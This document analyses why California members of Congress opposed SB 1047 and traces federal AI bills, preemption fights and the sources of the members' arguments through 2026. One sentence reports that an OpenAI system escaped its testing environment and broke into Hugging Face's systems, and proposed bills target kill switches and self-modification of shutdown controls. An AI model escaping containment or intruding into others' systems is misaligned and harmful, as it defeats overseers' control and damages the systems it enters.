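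National security is a better reason to treat AI differently from net neutrality and data privacy, because AI could help someone build a nuclear weapon and defence is a federal job. Lofgren still relied on this distinction at the 2025 hearing, where she said Wiener's bill had "overreached in the national security effort". However, SB 1047 required private companies to test their products and take reasonable care, and did not try to run defence or foreign policy. States have long had similar requirements for other dangerous products.

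The remaining difference is that the federal government was abandoning net neutrality in 2018, whereas in 2024, according to Lofgren and Eshoo, it was making progress on AI. They cited the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they had helped write, and the risk management framework that NIST had produced as a result. They also cited federal research programmes, 15 Science Committee hearings since 2019 that focused heavily on AI risks, and the House AI task force's meetings with dozens of experts. They wrote that Congress was proceeding "to formulate a regulatory scheme for AI".

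This gives a coherent rule that a state should step in when the federal government retreats and hold back when it is at work. The rule would explain most of their record. But the items they listed were research, voluntary guidance and discussion. None of them required a company to test a powerful model before releasing it, so the argument depended on a prediction that Congress would soon do more.

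### What Congress has enacted

Congress has still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, more than two years after the veto. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, showed only one enacted law as of 3 August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, targets the sharing of intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. This is one of the present harms that Lofgren had accused SB 1047 of neglecting, but the act does not address weapons or loss of control.

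Even that law drew on earlier state laws. In a June 2025 letter to Senate leaders about state AI laws, Doris Matsui of Sacramento and other California House members explained that Congress had been able to learn from five years of state laws on such images before it wrote its own (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). Congress had followed the states on this subject, although Lofgren and Eshoo had wanted California to defer to Congress.

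Lofgren has continued to work on the bills she favours. On 25 June 2026 the Science Committee approved ten AI bills, which *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) describes. One would give a federal centre for measuring the risks of advanced AI a basis in statute. Another would have NIST keep a database of security and safety flaws in AI systems, and a third would have it write guidance on documenting models. Others deal with education, federal data and the energy and water use of data centres.

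These ten bills fit Lofgren's complaint to Wiener in August 2024 that nobody had reliable tests for AI safety. They would help build the tests, but nothing in her description would require developers to run them. The bills have also moved slowly. Eshoo first introduced one of them, the CREATE AI Act, which would make a pilot programme for AI research permanent. Lofgren said it had been "ready for the finish line" in the previous Congress. In Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), she said she hoped the full House would take up the bills before this Congress ended.

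### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans tested the members' views by adding a clause to a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," other AI systems, or automated decision systems for ten years. The clause offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

Wiener and other California legislators from both parties wrote to House leaders to object to the moratorium, and copied in the state's whole congressional delegation. Members of the California Legislature (2025) agreed that a patchwork of state laws was undesirable and supported targeted federal regulation of high-risk AI, but complained that the moratorium would force the states to do nothing while Congress also did nothing. They also thought the moratorium was probably unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court had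 ruled in a 2018 sports betting case that Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium 30 to 24 along party lines, according to LAist. Peters and Barragán were among the 24 Democrats who voted against it. The full House then passed the budget bill by a single vote on 22 May, according to IVN. Of the nine members, Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress by then, and the other seven voted no with the rest of their party. Those votes are weak evidence of the seven members' views on AI, because Democrats had many other reasons to oppose a Republican budget. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

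The September hearing is better evidence. Lofgren repeated her criticism of SB 1047 but said that proposals to "simply preempt while we have nothing put together now are problematic". She also admitted problems with the federal work she had relied on in 2024. The bipartisan AI task force had taken "the first step" but had not finished its work, and House leaders had not revived it in the new Congress. She said DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had "eviscerated" NIST, and she did not see how NIST could do what Congress hoped.

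Correa, who had also signed the letter asking for a veto, was blunter. He told the witnesses that the choice between local and federal control mattered less than the fact that "we just can't move on this stuff at the Federal level". He then asked Frazier to look at SB 53, which had not yet become law, and pressed him to say what he liked about it. Frazier named its whistleblower protections and called the bill "the least bad option" he had seen for regulating AI development. Correa did not say he regretted opposing SB 1047, but his point about federal inaction was almost the same as Wiener's main reply to the claim that Congress should regulate AI.

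### The second attempt at preemption

Republicans tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, while the White House prepared an executive order against state AI laws. Matsui and dozens of other House Democrats, including Khanna, Pelosi and Bera, sent congressional leaders a letter opposing both. They wrote that the federal government "has yet to enact, or even seriously discuss" a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). They praised SB 53 as "a common-sense framework" and called the states "laboratories of democracy".

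This is hard to reconcile with what Lofgren and Eshoo had told Rivas fifteen months earlier, that Congress was designing a regulatory scheme. Khanna, Pelosi and Bera had not signed the Rivas letter, and SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, so they could praise SB 53 and still oppose SB 1047. But they had now endorsed a California law on frontier models, and they gave Congress's inaction as a reason for leaving such laws alone, as Wiener had in 2024.

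Lofgren, Peters, Barragán and Correa did not sign. Congress dropped the proposal from the defence bill, but on 11 December Trump issued the order, which threatened states that regulate AI with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds. Although Lofgren had not signed, she called the order "not lawful" in *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). She said that Trump should work with Congress to pass a federal standard if contradictory state laws worried him, and criticised Republicans as "missing in action" on AI legislation.

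Lofgren's position has therefore changed little, though she now describes Congress's progress differently. She still thinks, as she did in 2024, that Congress should write the rules for advanced AI, but she opposes overriding state laws before it has written any rules of its own.

### Federal rules in exchange for state powers

In 2026 the question became harder, because Congress finally had a proposal that would both preempt state laws and set federal rules. In March the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability without creating a new federal regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great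 American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* describes the draft's binding federal duties for "large frontier developers". In return, the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years.

Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) explains that federal law would govern the development of models, while states would keep their authority over use and deployment. Frazier had drawn a similar line. Obernolte and Trahan also revived the border argument from the Rivas letter, writing in an opinion article that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Unlike Lofgren and Eshoo in 2024, they could point to a specific federal text that would replace the state laws. Trahan had signed Matsui's letter against preemption six months earlier.

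Peters joined them in releasing the draft, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Of the signers still in office, he has done the most to turn the argument for federal regulation into legislation. On 23 July he also joined in sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI that grew out of the draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, calls it a national, risk-based framework. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending.

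Many Democrats disliked the June draft. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption. Three co-chairs of the House Democrats' own AI commission, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer (2026), rejected the draft on the day it came out, saying in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Lofgren is an ex officio co-chair, but her name is not on the statement.

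### Khanna's federal regulator

Khanna has changed his mind the most. In August 2024 he wanted lawmakers to begin with labels on AI products, privacy and antitrust, and he asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. In September 2026 he announced the Human Control Over AI Act and told CNBC that "there's actually a civilizational extinction risk". Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, summarised CNBC's account of the plan:

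- A new federal agency would license both the training and the release of frontier models.
- Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency.
- The agency would set standards for kill switches and for isolating models during tests.
- Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.
- Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.
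- Models could not improve themselves recursively, or change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards existed and the agency approved.

Nearly all of this goes beyond SB 1047. Wiener's bill required no licence and let a company judge whether its model was safe enough to release. Its shutdown requirement, which Lofgren had said would decimate whole ecosystems, looks modest next to the plan's threat of prison for an employee who disables a kill switch. Khanna based the plan on conversations with AI safety groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

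He could still say that he has been consistent about who should regulate, since his agency would be federal. But he signed Matsui's letter, which shows that he does not want the states to stop regulating in the meantime. He has changed his position on what the rules should contain, from opposing Wiener's bill to proposing something much stricter.

In July 2026, after an OpenAI system got out of its testing environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, Rep. Ted Lieu of Los Angeles and colleagues from both parties proposed a federal kill switch bill. According to his office's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, the bill would generally apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, the same dollar figure SB 1047 had used.

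### Wiener's plans for Congress

Wiener, who won Pelosi's seat in November 2026, now has the chance to write the federal law he said he preferred. He supports a strong federal regulator and cites Khanna's proposal as a model, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He also wants whistleblower protections, mandatory testing and audits, and a kill switch requirement, all of which were in SB 1047.

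Wiener has also become more demanding in other respects. On 3 December he called for "very strong action" within the new Congress's first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wants to block AI systems from improving themselves until strong guardrails exist, and perhaps permanently. He would also cap the computing power that companies devote to research, development and training, and steer computing towards consumer products and safety research. SB 1047 used computing power only to decide which models it covered and did not limit how much a company could use.

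Wiener opposes the other half of the federal argument, broad preemption, and wants national rules that leave states free to add their own. Richards had described this arrangement at the 2025 hearing, with Congress setting a general standard and letting states experiment with stricter ones. It would preserve California's role, but a company that trains one model for the whole country would still have to meet the toughest state's requirements, a situation that Peters and the other backers of the June draft wanted to end.

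Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, wrote that the incoming Democratic majority seemed ready to regulate AI comprehensively, but questioned how much influence a first-term member would have. Wiener himself was only "cautiously optimistic", because of Congress's record on technology and the difficulty of getting a bill past Trump.

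## Where the members' arguments came from

Critics of the eight-member letter thought its arguments resembled the technology industry's. Gandhi told the nine members that their "arguments and inaccuracies" echoed talking points from industry groups that resist regulation, though he left open whether this was deliberate. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) said the members appeared to echo the concerns of big technology companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely went further, writing in The Guardian that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had spread misleading claims about the bill, that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had "parroted" them in Fortune, and that eight congressional Democrats had then asked for a veto.

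Lofgren and Eshoo gave Speaker Rivas a different account. They wrote that they had "consulted extensively" with the Science Committee's minority staff, whom they described as mostly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts. They also cited the committee's hearings and their staff's regular contact with academics, civil society groups and federal agencies. But their list of contacts included "industry stakeholders of all sizes", open-source developers and venture capital. They never claimed to have formed their views without the industry, so both accounts could be partly true.

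### Who made the arguments first

Opponents of the bill had made many of the members' arguments months earlier. The AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, says it publicly raised concerns in May 2024, including the burden on open-source developers. On 14 June, ALEC Action (2024), a conservative group that works with state legislators, joined eight other organisations in warning the Legislature about the same burden. It objected that developers could face liability "if there is a chance of abuse by bad actors". By mid-July the opposition was larger than Gandhi had expected, he told Fortune (2024).

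On 1 July, Wiener answered Andreessen Horowitz's public comments. The firm sent him a 14-page reply on 2 August, signed by its chief legal officer (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The firm said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and had invested in nearly 100 AI development firms. On 6 August, Engine (2024), a non-profit that represents start-ups in policy debates, also wrote to Wiener, and Fortune published Li's article. Lofgren's letter followed on 7 August.

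Others had made these arguments before the members did, but the members may have arrived at them independently by reading the same bill. They also had a reason to write that week, because the bill was moving through the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

The dates also complicate the chain that Lovely described, because Li's article came out only a day before Lofgren's letter. If Lofgren's staff took arguments from Li, they either worked very fast or had heard her views beforehand. She and the staff could also have drawn on the same earlier source.

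### Four arguments in six documents

The table below traces four of the members' arguments from the Andreessen Horowitz letter to the Pelosi statement, quoting the closest matching words. Quotations from the eight-member letter are those published by Roll Call and Gandhi.

| Document (August 2024) | Immature science | Open source | Kill switch | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | "lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks" | The bill "privileges closed-source models" | Covers all such models, "whether in the control of the developer or not" | Developers "leaving California or cutting the state out" |
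| Engine, 6 August | Certifying safety before training is "guesswork at best" | Would "restrict the availability" of open models | No match | Developers may turn to work "outside of the State of California" |
| Li, 6 August | No match | "will shackle open-source development" | The program "can be shut down at any time" | No match |
| Lofgren letter, 7 August | "still in its infancy" | Developers will "stop releasing open-source models" | Developers could "turn off the AI system at any time" | Companies may "incorporate in other jurisdictions" |
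| Eight-member letter, 15 August | "still in their infancy" | "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control" users | No match in the published quotations | Companies may "incorporate in other jurisdictions" |
| Pelosi statement, 16 August | No match | No match; refers readers to Li | No match | No match |

The letter that Lofgren led with eight members copies directly from her own earlier letter to Wiener. It repeats her sentence about companies leaving California almost word for word, along with her mistaken claim that the bill required developers to follow guidance from NIST. By contrast, her letter to Wiener shares only short phrases with the three documents that came before it, none of which uses the word "infancy".

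Lofgren's letter most closely resembles the Andreessen Horowitz letter in its passage on companies leaving California. The firm warned that developers might leave the state or keep their products out of it, and called this not "a far-fetched possibility". Its examples were Apple and Meta, which had recently announced that they would withhold some AI products from the European Union. Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models, wrote that this was "not entirely speculative", and gave Meta as an example. Both letters cite the same 18 July article from the news site The Verge.

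A committee staff member looking for a recent example could easily have found that article. Two writers are less likely to have independently put the same two warnings, the same reassurance and the same example in the same order, five days apart. Still, Lofgren did not use two other examples the firm cited, Apple's new campus in North Carolina and Tesla's move to Texas.

The other two arguments are weaker evidence of borrowing. On testing, each writer had a different complaint. Engine thought developers could not certify a model's safety before training it, Andreessen Horowitz worried that auditors would have no common criteria, and Lofgren thought the whole field was too young. The open-source argument had been public since at least May, so Lofgren could have taken it from many sources.

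Lofgren also left out three of Andreessen Horowitz's main objections. The firm had told Wiener that the bill would cover start-ups, expose company officers to criminal penalties for perjury, and violate the US Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. The warning about criminal penalties was among the industry's best known. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator had said that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, a claim Wiener called "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

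Lofgren also complained, as Andreessen Horowitz did not, that the bill ignored discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, which is a reason to pass more AI rules. The firm argued that existing law already prohibited many of the harms the bill addressed. If her staff worked from the firm's letter, they used only parts of it and added material that did not serve the firm's interests.

### The repeated mistake about the kill switch

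Shared mistakes are better evidence of borrowing than shared opinions. Many people could decide for themselves that the bill would hurt open-source developers, but fewer would independently make the same mistake about the same provision. All three writers who raised the shutdown requirement before 15 August described it as a threat to people who built on someone else's model, yet it did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

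Andreessen Horowitz supported its reading by pointing to the draft's definition of a full shutdown, which did not clearly exempt every copy outside the developer's control. The firm added that developers would have to build a shutdown switch into every model, since they could not know before training whether the bill would cover it. It warned that hackers could then exploit the switch.

Li gave no legal argument. She wrote that models above the threshold would need a mechanism to shut them down "at any time", that programmers would hesitate to build on software that might be deleted, and that the result would "devastate the open-source community". Lofgren wrote the next day that developers would be able to turn off an AI system "at any time", that no entrepreneur would build a product on such a system, and that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models. Her passage is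 much closer to Li's than to the firm's, and it does not mention hackers or the definition.

Lofgren raised the subject of shutdown in her paragraph on open-source models, where the objection only makes sense if a developer could switch off a copy on someone else's computer, though she never wrote this outright.

An innocent explanation is possible because the draft was confusing. Tiell, an outside expert quoted in GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”*, also thought the bill seemed to assume that developers could control derivatives of their models. He warned that this could damage the commercial viability of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Lofgren's staff may have misread the text in the same way.

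However, they could have found corrections. The Assembly committee's June analysis explained that a downloaded model would contain no permanent kill switch, and Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that the duty "only applies to models within the control of the developer". The firm quoted his explanation and disputed it. Lofgren did not indicate that anyone disagreed with her reading. This omission makes it more likely that her staff took the claim from someone else's summary of the bill, but it does not show whose.

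Her mistake about NIST, however, suggests that at least part of the letter came from her staff's own reading of the bill. None of the three earlier documents claimed that the bill would force companies to follow NIST's voluntary guidance. An early version of the bill had required something close to this, so the most likely explanation is that her staff read an old draft. They also had reason to look for such a provision, because the Science Committee oversees NIST.

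### Fei-Fei Li and her investor

Li was the most prominent academic opponent of the bill. She co-directed Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, and journalists often called her the "godmother of AI". In her Fortune article, Li (2024) argued that developers could not predict every use of their models and would act defensively if the law held them liable for misuse.

She was especially concerned about universities. She wrote that students learn by studying open-weight models and would suffer if companies stopped releasing them. Academic models were still too small for the bill to cover, but she feared this would change if governments invested more in university research, as she wanted them to. She also objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She supported AI legislation in principle and offered to help Wiener write a better bill.

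Li had also founded an AI company, World Labs, and Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill, had invested in it. Her article did not mention the investment, and Fortune's note about her described her only as a computer scientist. On 9 August, the newsletter Transformer criticised Li for the omission and reported that the company had raised $100 million from the firm and other investors. By the time of the veto, the total was $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

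Li clearly influenced two of the members' documents. Lovely reported in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the eight-member letter prominently cited Li's article. Pelosi referred readers to Li and called her "one of the top AI thinkers globally". Lovely noted that neither the members nor Pelosi mentioned Li's investor, and it is unclear whether they knew about the investment. Lofgren's letter to Wiener did not cite Li.

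It is harder to show that Li took her arguments from Andreessen Horowitz, and "parroted" fairly describes at most part of her article. The firm's investment was a conflict of interest that she should have disclosed, but it does not prove that the firm supplied her views. She shared its claims about liability and the kill switch, but its letter does not include her complaint about bias and deepfakes or her concern for universities, which was one of her main points.

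Transformer also found a more direct connection between the firm and Lofgren. Her letter to Wiener first became public when Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted it on Twitter. Transformer suggested that the firm might have had "some involvement in its creation and/or distribution". The fact that Casado had a copy is reasonable evidence that the firm had a contact close to the letter, but it is weak evidence of who wrote it, because people often share finished letters with allies. Similarly, the members' donors and family ties may explain whom they listen to but cannot show where a particular sentence came from.

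### The members' own sources

Lofgren's letter to Wiener had four footnotes. Besides the article from The Verge, she cited Kapoor and colleagues on the risks of open models, NTIA's report, and a 2017 Google Research post about the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. She used the post to show that open science had produced many of the field's advances. She cited no source for her passages on the kill switch or immature science.

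She and Eshoo gave Rivas a longer list twelve days later. It included:

- testimony that the linguist Emily Bender gave the Science Committee in October 2023, which they said "directly contradicted" many of the bill's assumptions
- a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe on problems in AI safety
- a 2023 paper that questioned whether language models really acquire new abilities suddenly as they grow
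- a 2023 statement on safety and openness, published by Mozilla
- a 2023 article in Nature about the danger of letting large technology companies control AI in health care.

All of these sources were older than the bill. Bender is a well-known critic of the AI industry's claims about its products, and the Nature article did little to help the largest companies. The Science Committee had therefore heard doubts about catastrophic AI risk long before the campaign against SB 1047, from people with no obvious reason to help Andreessen Horowitz. This is the best evidence for the members' account, but a writer can add footnotes to an argument after hearing it somewhere else, and most of these sources appeared only in the last letter.

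Industry also had some input into the government evidence. NTIA asked for public comments before writing its report, and Andreessen Horowitz and Engine each submitted one on 27 March 2024. But these were only two of the submissions, and the agency reached its own conclusions.

The members may even have taken one point from Wiener, who had defended SB 1047 to Lofgren by saying that about 30 other AI bills were pending. Four days later, the eight members used those bills as a reason to reject SB 1047, writing that California was considering more than 30 and that these had "a firmer evidentiary basis" than SB 1047, as quoted in Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*.

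Independent critics made some of the same arguments. In the week of Lofgren's letter, academic researchers published a statement against the bill. They included faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses, and postdoctoral researchers and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, quoted their complaint about the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". The researchers also feared that companies would release fewer open models for them to study. Their view of the science was closer to Lofgren's than anything in the Andreessen Horowitz letter was.

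Mozilla is another example, though it has an interest in open-source software. Its president, Surman, told Roll Call that the bill would probably have shut out everyone who built on open source, from Meta to universities and non-profits. He said Mozilla was not against regulating AI, "just the opposite", and thought California could lead on it. Platformer, which is often critical of the technology industry it covers, was also sympathetic to the members and considered the bill premature.

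These critics show that a person could reach the arguments about testing and open source without help from a venture capital firm. They do much less to explain the kill-switch claim, since Surman did not make it in his interview and it does not appear in CalChamber's account of the researchers' statement. Of the four arguments, the kill-switch claim looks the most likely to have been taken from someone else, while Lofgren's doubts about the science look the most likely to have originated with her committee.

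### How trade groups cited the members

Industry also drew on the members' intervention. By 9 August, two days after Lofgren wrote to Wiener, the California Chamber of Commerce, which led a business coalition against the bill, was promoting her letter alongside Li's article and the researchers' statement. It could now present its position as one shared by "Tech Experts" and a "Leading Calif. Democrat".

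Other groups cited the members when they asked Newsom for a veto. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to him on 22 August and cited Lofgren's letter and Khanna's statement in its footnotes. On 27 August a coalition that included the trade association NetChoice, the free-market R Street Institute and Engine sent a joint request, which NetChoice (2024) published with a quotation from the eight-member letter. The same text appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024).

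In a letter of 30 August, SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, cited the opposition of several California members of Congress. Two more associations cited the members in their publicity. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) presented a coalition letter as following "growing opposition" from the state's congressional delegation and Pelosi. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) named all eight signers and Pelosi in a statement the next day, but wrongly called her the House minority leader.

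On 6 August, Engine told Wiener that the bill demanded guesswork about safety and would discourage open models. Nine days later, the eight members raised similar objections with Newsom, and Engine then signed a letter that quoted them in support of a veto. A reader of that letter might have taken the members' objections as independent confirmation of the trade groups' views, but the objections confirmed very little if the members had got them from the groups.

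The fact that lobbyists cited the members cannot show whether they influenced the members' arguments. Lobbyists quote any politician who agrees with them, and they would have quoted the members even if Lofgren's staff had never spoken to a lobbyist. The members gave them the support of prominent Democrats from the governor's own state, which an investor or trade association could not supply for itself.

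### Records that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be dated drafts of Lofgren's letter to Wiener that show who edited them. If the kill-switch passage first appeared in an email from a lobbyist, Lovely's account would be largely right. If a staff member wrote it in June while reading the bill, its resemblance to Li's article would be a coincidence, or perhaps the staff member and Li had heard the same complaint. It would also help to have emails from July and early August between the committee's staff, Andreessen Horowitz and Li's institute, and an explanation from Casado of how he got the letter.

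Few of these records are likely to appear soon. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents from federal agencies, does not apply to Congress, and the House generally keeps unpublished committee records closed for 30 years. The letters to Wiener and Rivas named the same member of the committee's minority staff as the contact for questions, and he could probably tell researchers more about the letters' origins than they could learn by comparing the texts.

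## Why members of Congress entered a state fight

The nine members of Congress who publicly opposed SB 1047 said they knew AI policy and had a duty to speak. Journalists and supporters of the bill pointed to the companies in the members' districts, to money and, in Pelosi's case, to Wiener's ambition to take her seat. More than one of these explanations can be true, and some fit certain members better than others.

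### How unusual the step was

Lofgren and the eight members who wrote to Newsom acknowledged that they seldom commented on state bills. Korte and Gardiner's *Sacramento's AI fight goes national* (2024), a Politico newsletter, called Lofgren's letter an "unusual step" the morning after she sent it. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) also described opposition from members of Congress as unusual.

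Pelosi's statement was even more unusual. Lovely wrote in The American Prospect that it appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state legislation. She had spoken about state bills before, including Wiener's 2018 net neutrality bill, which she praised.

On 13 August, Politico (2024) observed that California's legislators could effectively set AI standards for the whole country within three weeks, and that the bill's opponents knew it. Few state bills have that reach, so representatives who normally ignored California legislation had some reason to intervene.

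Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an Assembly Democrat who had her own AI bill that year, told Politico it was "cute" that the members of Congress were opposing legislation while "failing to do anything", and that she would have preferred Congress to act. Gandhi was surprised that members "mired in gridlock" over federal AI rules would try to stop a state from making its own.

### Conviction and committee work

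In a letter that House Science Committee Democrats posted, Lofgren told Wiener that she felt "an obligation to provide input" as ranking member of the committee with jurisdiction over AI, and that she had "carefully reviewed" the bill's proposals. In their letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo attributed their views to "extensive work on AI policy".

Pelosi relied on the same expertise. *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (Pelosi, 2024) describes what President Biden and Congress were doing about AI before it turns to the bill. It presents her opinion as "the view of many of us in Congress" and describes Lofgren as the top Democrat on "the Committee of jurisdiction". Pelosi had no committee seat of her own, so she was largely vouching for her colleagues' judgement.

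Lofgren's later conduct supports her account. She kept working on how to measure AI risks, and she opposed preempting state laws before federal rules existed, although much of the AI industry wanted preemption. If she had taken her August 2024 position only to please the industry, she would probably have acted differently a year later.

Lofgren's committee role also gave her a more self-interested motive to oppose the bill, because a committee that hopes to write national rules for AI loses some of its importance if California writes them first. She never gave this as a reason, and she could have had this motive while sincerely doubting the bill.

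Lofgren's expertise explains why she had an opinion on SB 1047, but not why she published it. She could have called Wiener, a fellow Bay Area Democrat, months earlier, but he said he first heard of her concerns through her letter. Despite her careful review, the letter contained mistakes about NIST guidance and the shutdown requirement. These are weak evidence of insincerity, because people who believe their arguments also make mistakes.

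### Districts that house the industry

Four of the nine members represented districts where much of the AI industry is based. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, in Pelosi's district. Google's is in Mountain View, which Eshoo represented, and Nvidia's is in Santa Clara, in Khanna's district. Lofgren's district covered much of San Jose.

Representatives are supposed to care about local employers, and these members openly said they did. If Lofgren believed her warning that companies would leave or withhold their products, she had an ordinary reason to object, whether or not any company had asked her to.

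Another local Democrat, San Francisco mayor London Breed, reacted similarly. Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, wrote in an open letter that "more work" was needed to bring industry, government and community groups together before legislating, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. She was running for re-election as mayor that year, not for Congress, so her letter suggests that a San Francisco politician could oppose the bill without considering who would succeed Pelosi.

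Pelosi's record supports the same explanation. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told NOTUS that she had kept her constituents happy by pursuing "as light a touch of regulation as possible". NOTUS's *The Race to Replace Nancy Pelosi Could Be All About Tech Regulation* also reports complaints from supporters of tech regulation that she had failed to pass social media rules and delayed antitrust bills when Democrats were in power. On this account, her opposition to SB 1047 continued her long-standing approach to the industry.

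This would also explain why she backed Wiener in 2018 and opposed him in 2024. Both times she took the side that many local technology companies preferred. Many internet companies supported net neutrality, which restricted telephone and cable companies, while SB 1047 would have restricted AI developers, several of them in her district.

Representing San Francisco may have made Pelosi's position easier to take, but it did not force her to take it. Wiener had almost the same constituents, and he wrote the bill and kept defending it. His state Senate district overlapped almost entirely with Pelosi's House district, according to Dovere's *Democrats' internal fights sway the race to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (CNN, spring 2026).

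Voters also seem to have liked the bill, although poll results depended heavily on how the question described it. The California Chamber of Commerce's August poll found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against, after telling respondents that the law would create a new regulatory agency and could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. In polls by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, support rose from 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August. The American Prospect published both wordings, and the institute's was much fairer.

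The best guide to voters' views is a poll whose wording supporters and opponents of the bill negotiated. It found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against, with strong support among technology workers, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. These figures were statewide, and many respondents were probably hearing about SB 1047 for the first time, but they still make it hard to argue that the members were carrying out their voters' wishes. The interests of employers and investors best explain the members' behaviour.

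### Donations, shares and a daughter at Google

Lovely made the most detailed case that money mattered. Using data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political donations, he looked at the 20 largest career contributors to each of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. He found $2.7 million from leading AI companies and AI investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies that belonged to trade groups opposing the bill. The total, $4.2 million, was nearly half of what the three received from their top 20 contributors. Google, which had written letters against SB 1047, was the largest source, at almost $1 million.

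The figures for donations "from" a company combine money from its political action committee (PAC) with donations by its employees. Federal law bars companies from donating directly to candidates. A PAC can give a candidate no more than $10,000 over a primary and general election, so much of the Google total must have come from individuals. That total would include a donation from a Google engineer who supported Khanna because of his views on health care.

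The $4.2 million also built up over many years. Eshoo entered the House in 1993, Lofgren in 1995 and Khanna in 2017, so it averages roughly $60,000 per member for each year in office. A politician would notice that amount, but much of the money arrived before anyone had proposed a law on frontier AI, so it cannot have been payment for opposing SB 1047. The "nearly half" is also a share of the top-20 money only, and would be smaller as a share of everything the three had raised.

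The largest gap in this evidence is that Lovely did not publish equivalent totals for the other five signers, or for California Democrats who stayed out of the fight. If the members who stayed out had received as much from technology companies, the donations would not explain why these three acted. Politicians from Silicon Valley receive technology money partly because technology workers live there, and donors like to support people who already agree with them. The figures therefore show a close relationship between the three members and the industry, but not whether the donations influenced the members' positions.

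Money could still have influenced members without anyone making a deal. A member who has spent decades raising funds from technology executives hears their worries often and may come to find them reasonable. Lovely noted in The Nation that Lofgren had resisted earlier attempts to regulate the industry. Her record could reflect her own convictions, her donors' influence, or a long friendship with donors who already agree with her.

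Lofgren also had a family tie to Google, where her daughter worked on the legal team. Journalists were right to report this, because a parent may sympathise with a child's employer. But Lovely did not report that the daughter had worked on SB 1047 or discussed it with her mother. In the letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo warned that the bill might cement the "existing dominance" of large AI companies and help them shape regulation to protect their power. Google is one of those companies, so its lawyers probably would not have chosen that argument, although Google wanted the same outcome as Lofgren.

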